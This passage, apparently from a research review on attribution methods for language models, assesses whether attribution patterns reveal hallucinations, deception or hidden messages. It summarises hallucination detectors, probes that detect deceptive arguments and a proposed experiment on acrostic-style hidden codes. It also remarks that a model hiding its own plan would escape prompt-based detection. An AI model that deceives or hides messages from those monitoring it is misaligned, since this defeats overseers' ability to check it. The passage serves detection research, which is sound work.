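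Further replacements could show how the apple affected the model's answer. If Mary puts an orange in the box and the model answers "orange", its answer follows the contents. Putting a pencil in a box labeled "apples" would show whether the model is simply biased toward the word "apple". Under the same instruction, a model that reports the contents would answer "pencil", while a biased one would still answer "apple". The answer "apple" would also be correct for John, so this test can be interpreted only alongside the original version.

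### Attribution as a warning sign

Leap also suggested that unusual attribution patterns might reveal hallucinations (fluent claims that are false or unsupported), deception, or messages hidden in ordinary text. It posed these as research questions and guessed that hallucinated text would generally have lower attribution scores.

Tong and colleagues' results show that the size of a score is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. They had a model choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. They then replaced the embeddings of one keyword, such as an award or a university, with an average embedding and measured how much the model's preference changed. The average change was 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for correct ones. Scores were lower for wrong answers with all five kinds of keyword, as Leap guessed, but they varied far more by kind of keyword. In correct answers,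 the average was 0.215 for occupations and 0.723 for education.

A pattern across several perturbations worked much better. One question describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as candidates. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associated the record label more strongly with Clapton. If so, removing the label should make the model more likely to choose Stewart and make "All-Stars" more influential. When the original answer is correct, removing the most influential keyword should make the model uncertain instead.

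Their detector perturbs each keyword, removes an influential one, and perturbs the rest again. A classifier then uses the resulting changes to predict whether the original answer was wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where the model had demonstrated knowledge of the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the full set. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without further training, the detector scored 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. On school mathematics it scored 0.747, below the 0.790 of SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers.

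This is the best evidence that attribution patterns can help detect hallucinations, and it supports combining perturbations rather than relying on one score. But the detector needs the model's weights, labelled errors to train on, and a second candidate answer. For open-ended questions, another language model had to supply that candidate.

Results for attention scores are mixed. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used them to look for hallucinations in clinical summaries. Of six ways of combining the token scores, only taking the maximum was clearly better than chance for Qwen3-8B. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traced outputs back through the model's layers and found that hallucinated words had patterns like those of linking words. Its heat map shows that the pattern can occur, but not how reliable it is.

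A claim can also have low attribution to a supplied text because the model correctly recalled it from memory. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) distinguishes claims that the text doesn't support from claims that are false. Using low scores to detect false claims would wrongly flag correctly recalled facts, and it could miss a false claim based on a misreading of the text.

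Another difficulty is that a score applies to only one prompt. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) object in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that the same tokens can produce a different output in another context. They put parts of a prompt into many randomly varied texts and measured how often the same false claim returned. In one case, adding a sentence about a singer who never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. They report that their method finds the causes of hallucinations better than standard attribution does. It explains hallucinations but doesn't detect them, because it starts from a claim already known to be false.

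*Shaking to Reveal* (2025) tries to detect hallucinations by adding a learned perturbation to each question and answer and comparing the resulting shifts inside the model, which differ between true and hallucinated answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it improved AUROC by 4.78 per cent over earlier methods. This supports the broader idea that perturbations can reveal hallucinations, but the method doesn't use scores for the words of the prompt.

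For deception, the closest tests also use the model's internals. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 per cent for those above 7 billion, and over 90 per cent for reasoning models. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict when a model's reasoning commits it to deception. Features of the model's attention scored between 0.62 and 0.69, while methods based only on the words scored close to 0.5. The signal seems real but weak. Neither result shows that perturbing a prompt through an API would reveal deception.

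The hypothesis about hidden messages is still untested. An experimenter could test it by giving a model a secret code such as 1011 and telling it to hide the digits in the first letters of an ordinary paragraph. PIZZA can score each output token separately, so she could change one digit and check whether this affects only certain words. She would also need comparison prompts that impose an equally strict pattern on the first letters without any secret, because the pattern alone might produce unusual scores. Even a successful test would cover only secrets in the prompt. If a model hid a plan of its own, no token in the prompt would correspond to the message.
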